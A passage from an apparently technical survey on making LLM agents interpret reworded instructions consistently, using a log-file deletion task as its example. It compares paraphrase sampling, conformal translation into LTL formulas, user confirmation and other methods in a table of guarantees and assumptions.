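If the server has an old log that a program still writes to, some rewordings of A may lead to a plan that deletes it and others to a plan that keeps it, so the agent should ask the user. If there is no such log, the agent has no reason to ask. The wording of C already settles whether to delete such a log. Acar and Goldweber make the question precise with an "ambiguity residue", a formula that describes exactly the unsettled cases, which are those where their strictest and most permissive acceptable formulas differ. Here it would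 describe the logs created more than 30 days ago and written to since.

A few rewordings can miss a disagreement. If 10% of wordings lead to a different plan, ten samples will reveal it 65% of the time and 30 samples 96% of the time. More samples don't help if every plan contains the same mistake, so this method helps with excess sensitivity but does almost nothing about excess invariance. For example, an agent that always deletes the old logs will make identical plans for every rewording of B and never ask.

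*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translates instructions into LTL formulas and lets the user set the share that it should translate correctly. It builds each formula by asking a language model a series of small questions. It measures the model's uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses examples with known answers to decide how much confidence is enough. When the model isn't confident enough, the system consults a second model and then, if necessary, the user.

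That share is an average over instructions like those in the examples. At 95%, one formula in 20 may still be wrong, and the errors could be concentrated in one kind of instruction, such as reversals. Rewording doesn't necessarily break the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions with four options, which are much simpler than plans. Its sets of possible answers contained the right one 90–96% of the time across original and reworded questions, against a target of 90%.

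Asking every time is safer, if the user can understand what they are approving. Bayat and colleagues' system translates its formula back into English and builds a controller only after the user confirms the result. It uses fixed rules for the translation because a language model might describe the formula it was supposed to write instead of the one it wrote. For file deletion, a list of the affected files is probably even clearer. Replacing `-delete` with `-print` in the `find` command lists the files without touching them. A user who asked for B and sees only old dates has a good chance of noticing, unless they approve such lists out of habit.

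### The guarantees side by side

| Method | Guarantee | Assumption | Failure it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for single actions | No action that breaks a declared rule runs | Every action passes through the gate, and the gate reads the state correctly | Unwanted actions that no rule forbids, and tasks left undone |
| Validating a plan against a goal | The plan reaches the formal goal | The descriptions of the state and the tools are accurate | A goal that mistranslates the instruction |
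| Choosing a strict formula | The formula allows nothing the user would forbid | The model never wrongly accepts a more permissive formula | Doing less than the user wanted |
| Sampling paraphrases | 300 successes in 300 runs put the failure rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence | Independent draws from the declared family, and a correct judge of end states | Rare or unsampled wordings, and reversals unless tested separately |
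| Rewriting into a standard form | Instructions with the same standard form give the agent the same input | The rewriter merges restatements and keeps different tasks apart | A reversal rewritten as the original |
| Consistency training | None, only fewer changed verdicts in tests | The training paraphrases keep their meaning | New wordings and reversals |
| Debiasing | For a certified example, at least 90% of random changes leave the answer right | Changes resemble the random ones used to compute the certificate | Paraphrases, reversals and whole plans |
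| Conformal translation | A chosen share of instructions gets the right formula | New instructions resemble the calibration examples | Errors concentrated in one kind of instruction |
| Asking when plans differ | The agent acts only if all the sampled plans have the same effect | The samples include the readings that matter, and the test copy matches the server | A mistake that all the plans share |
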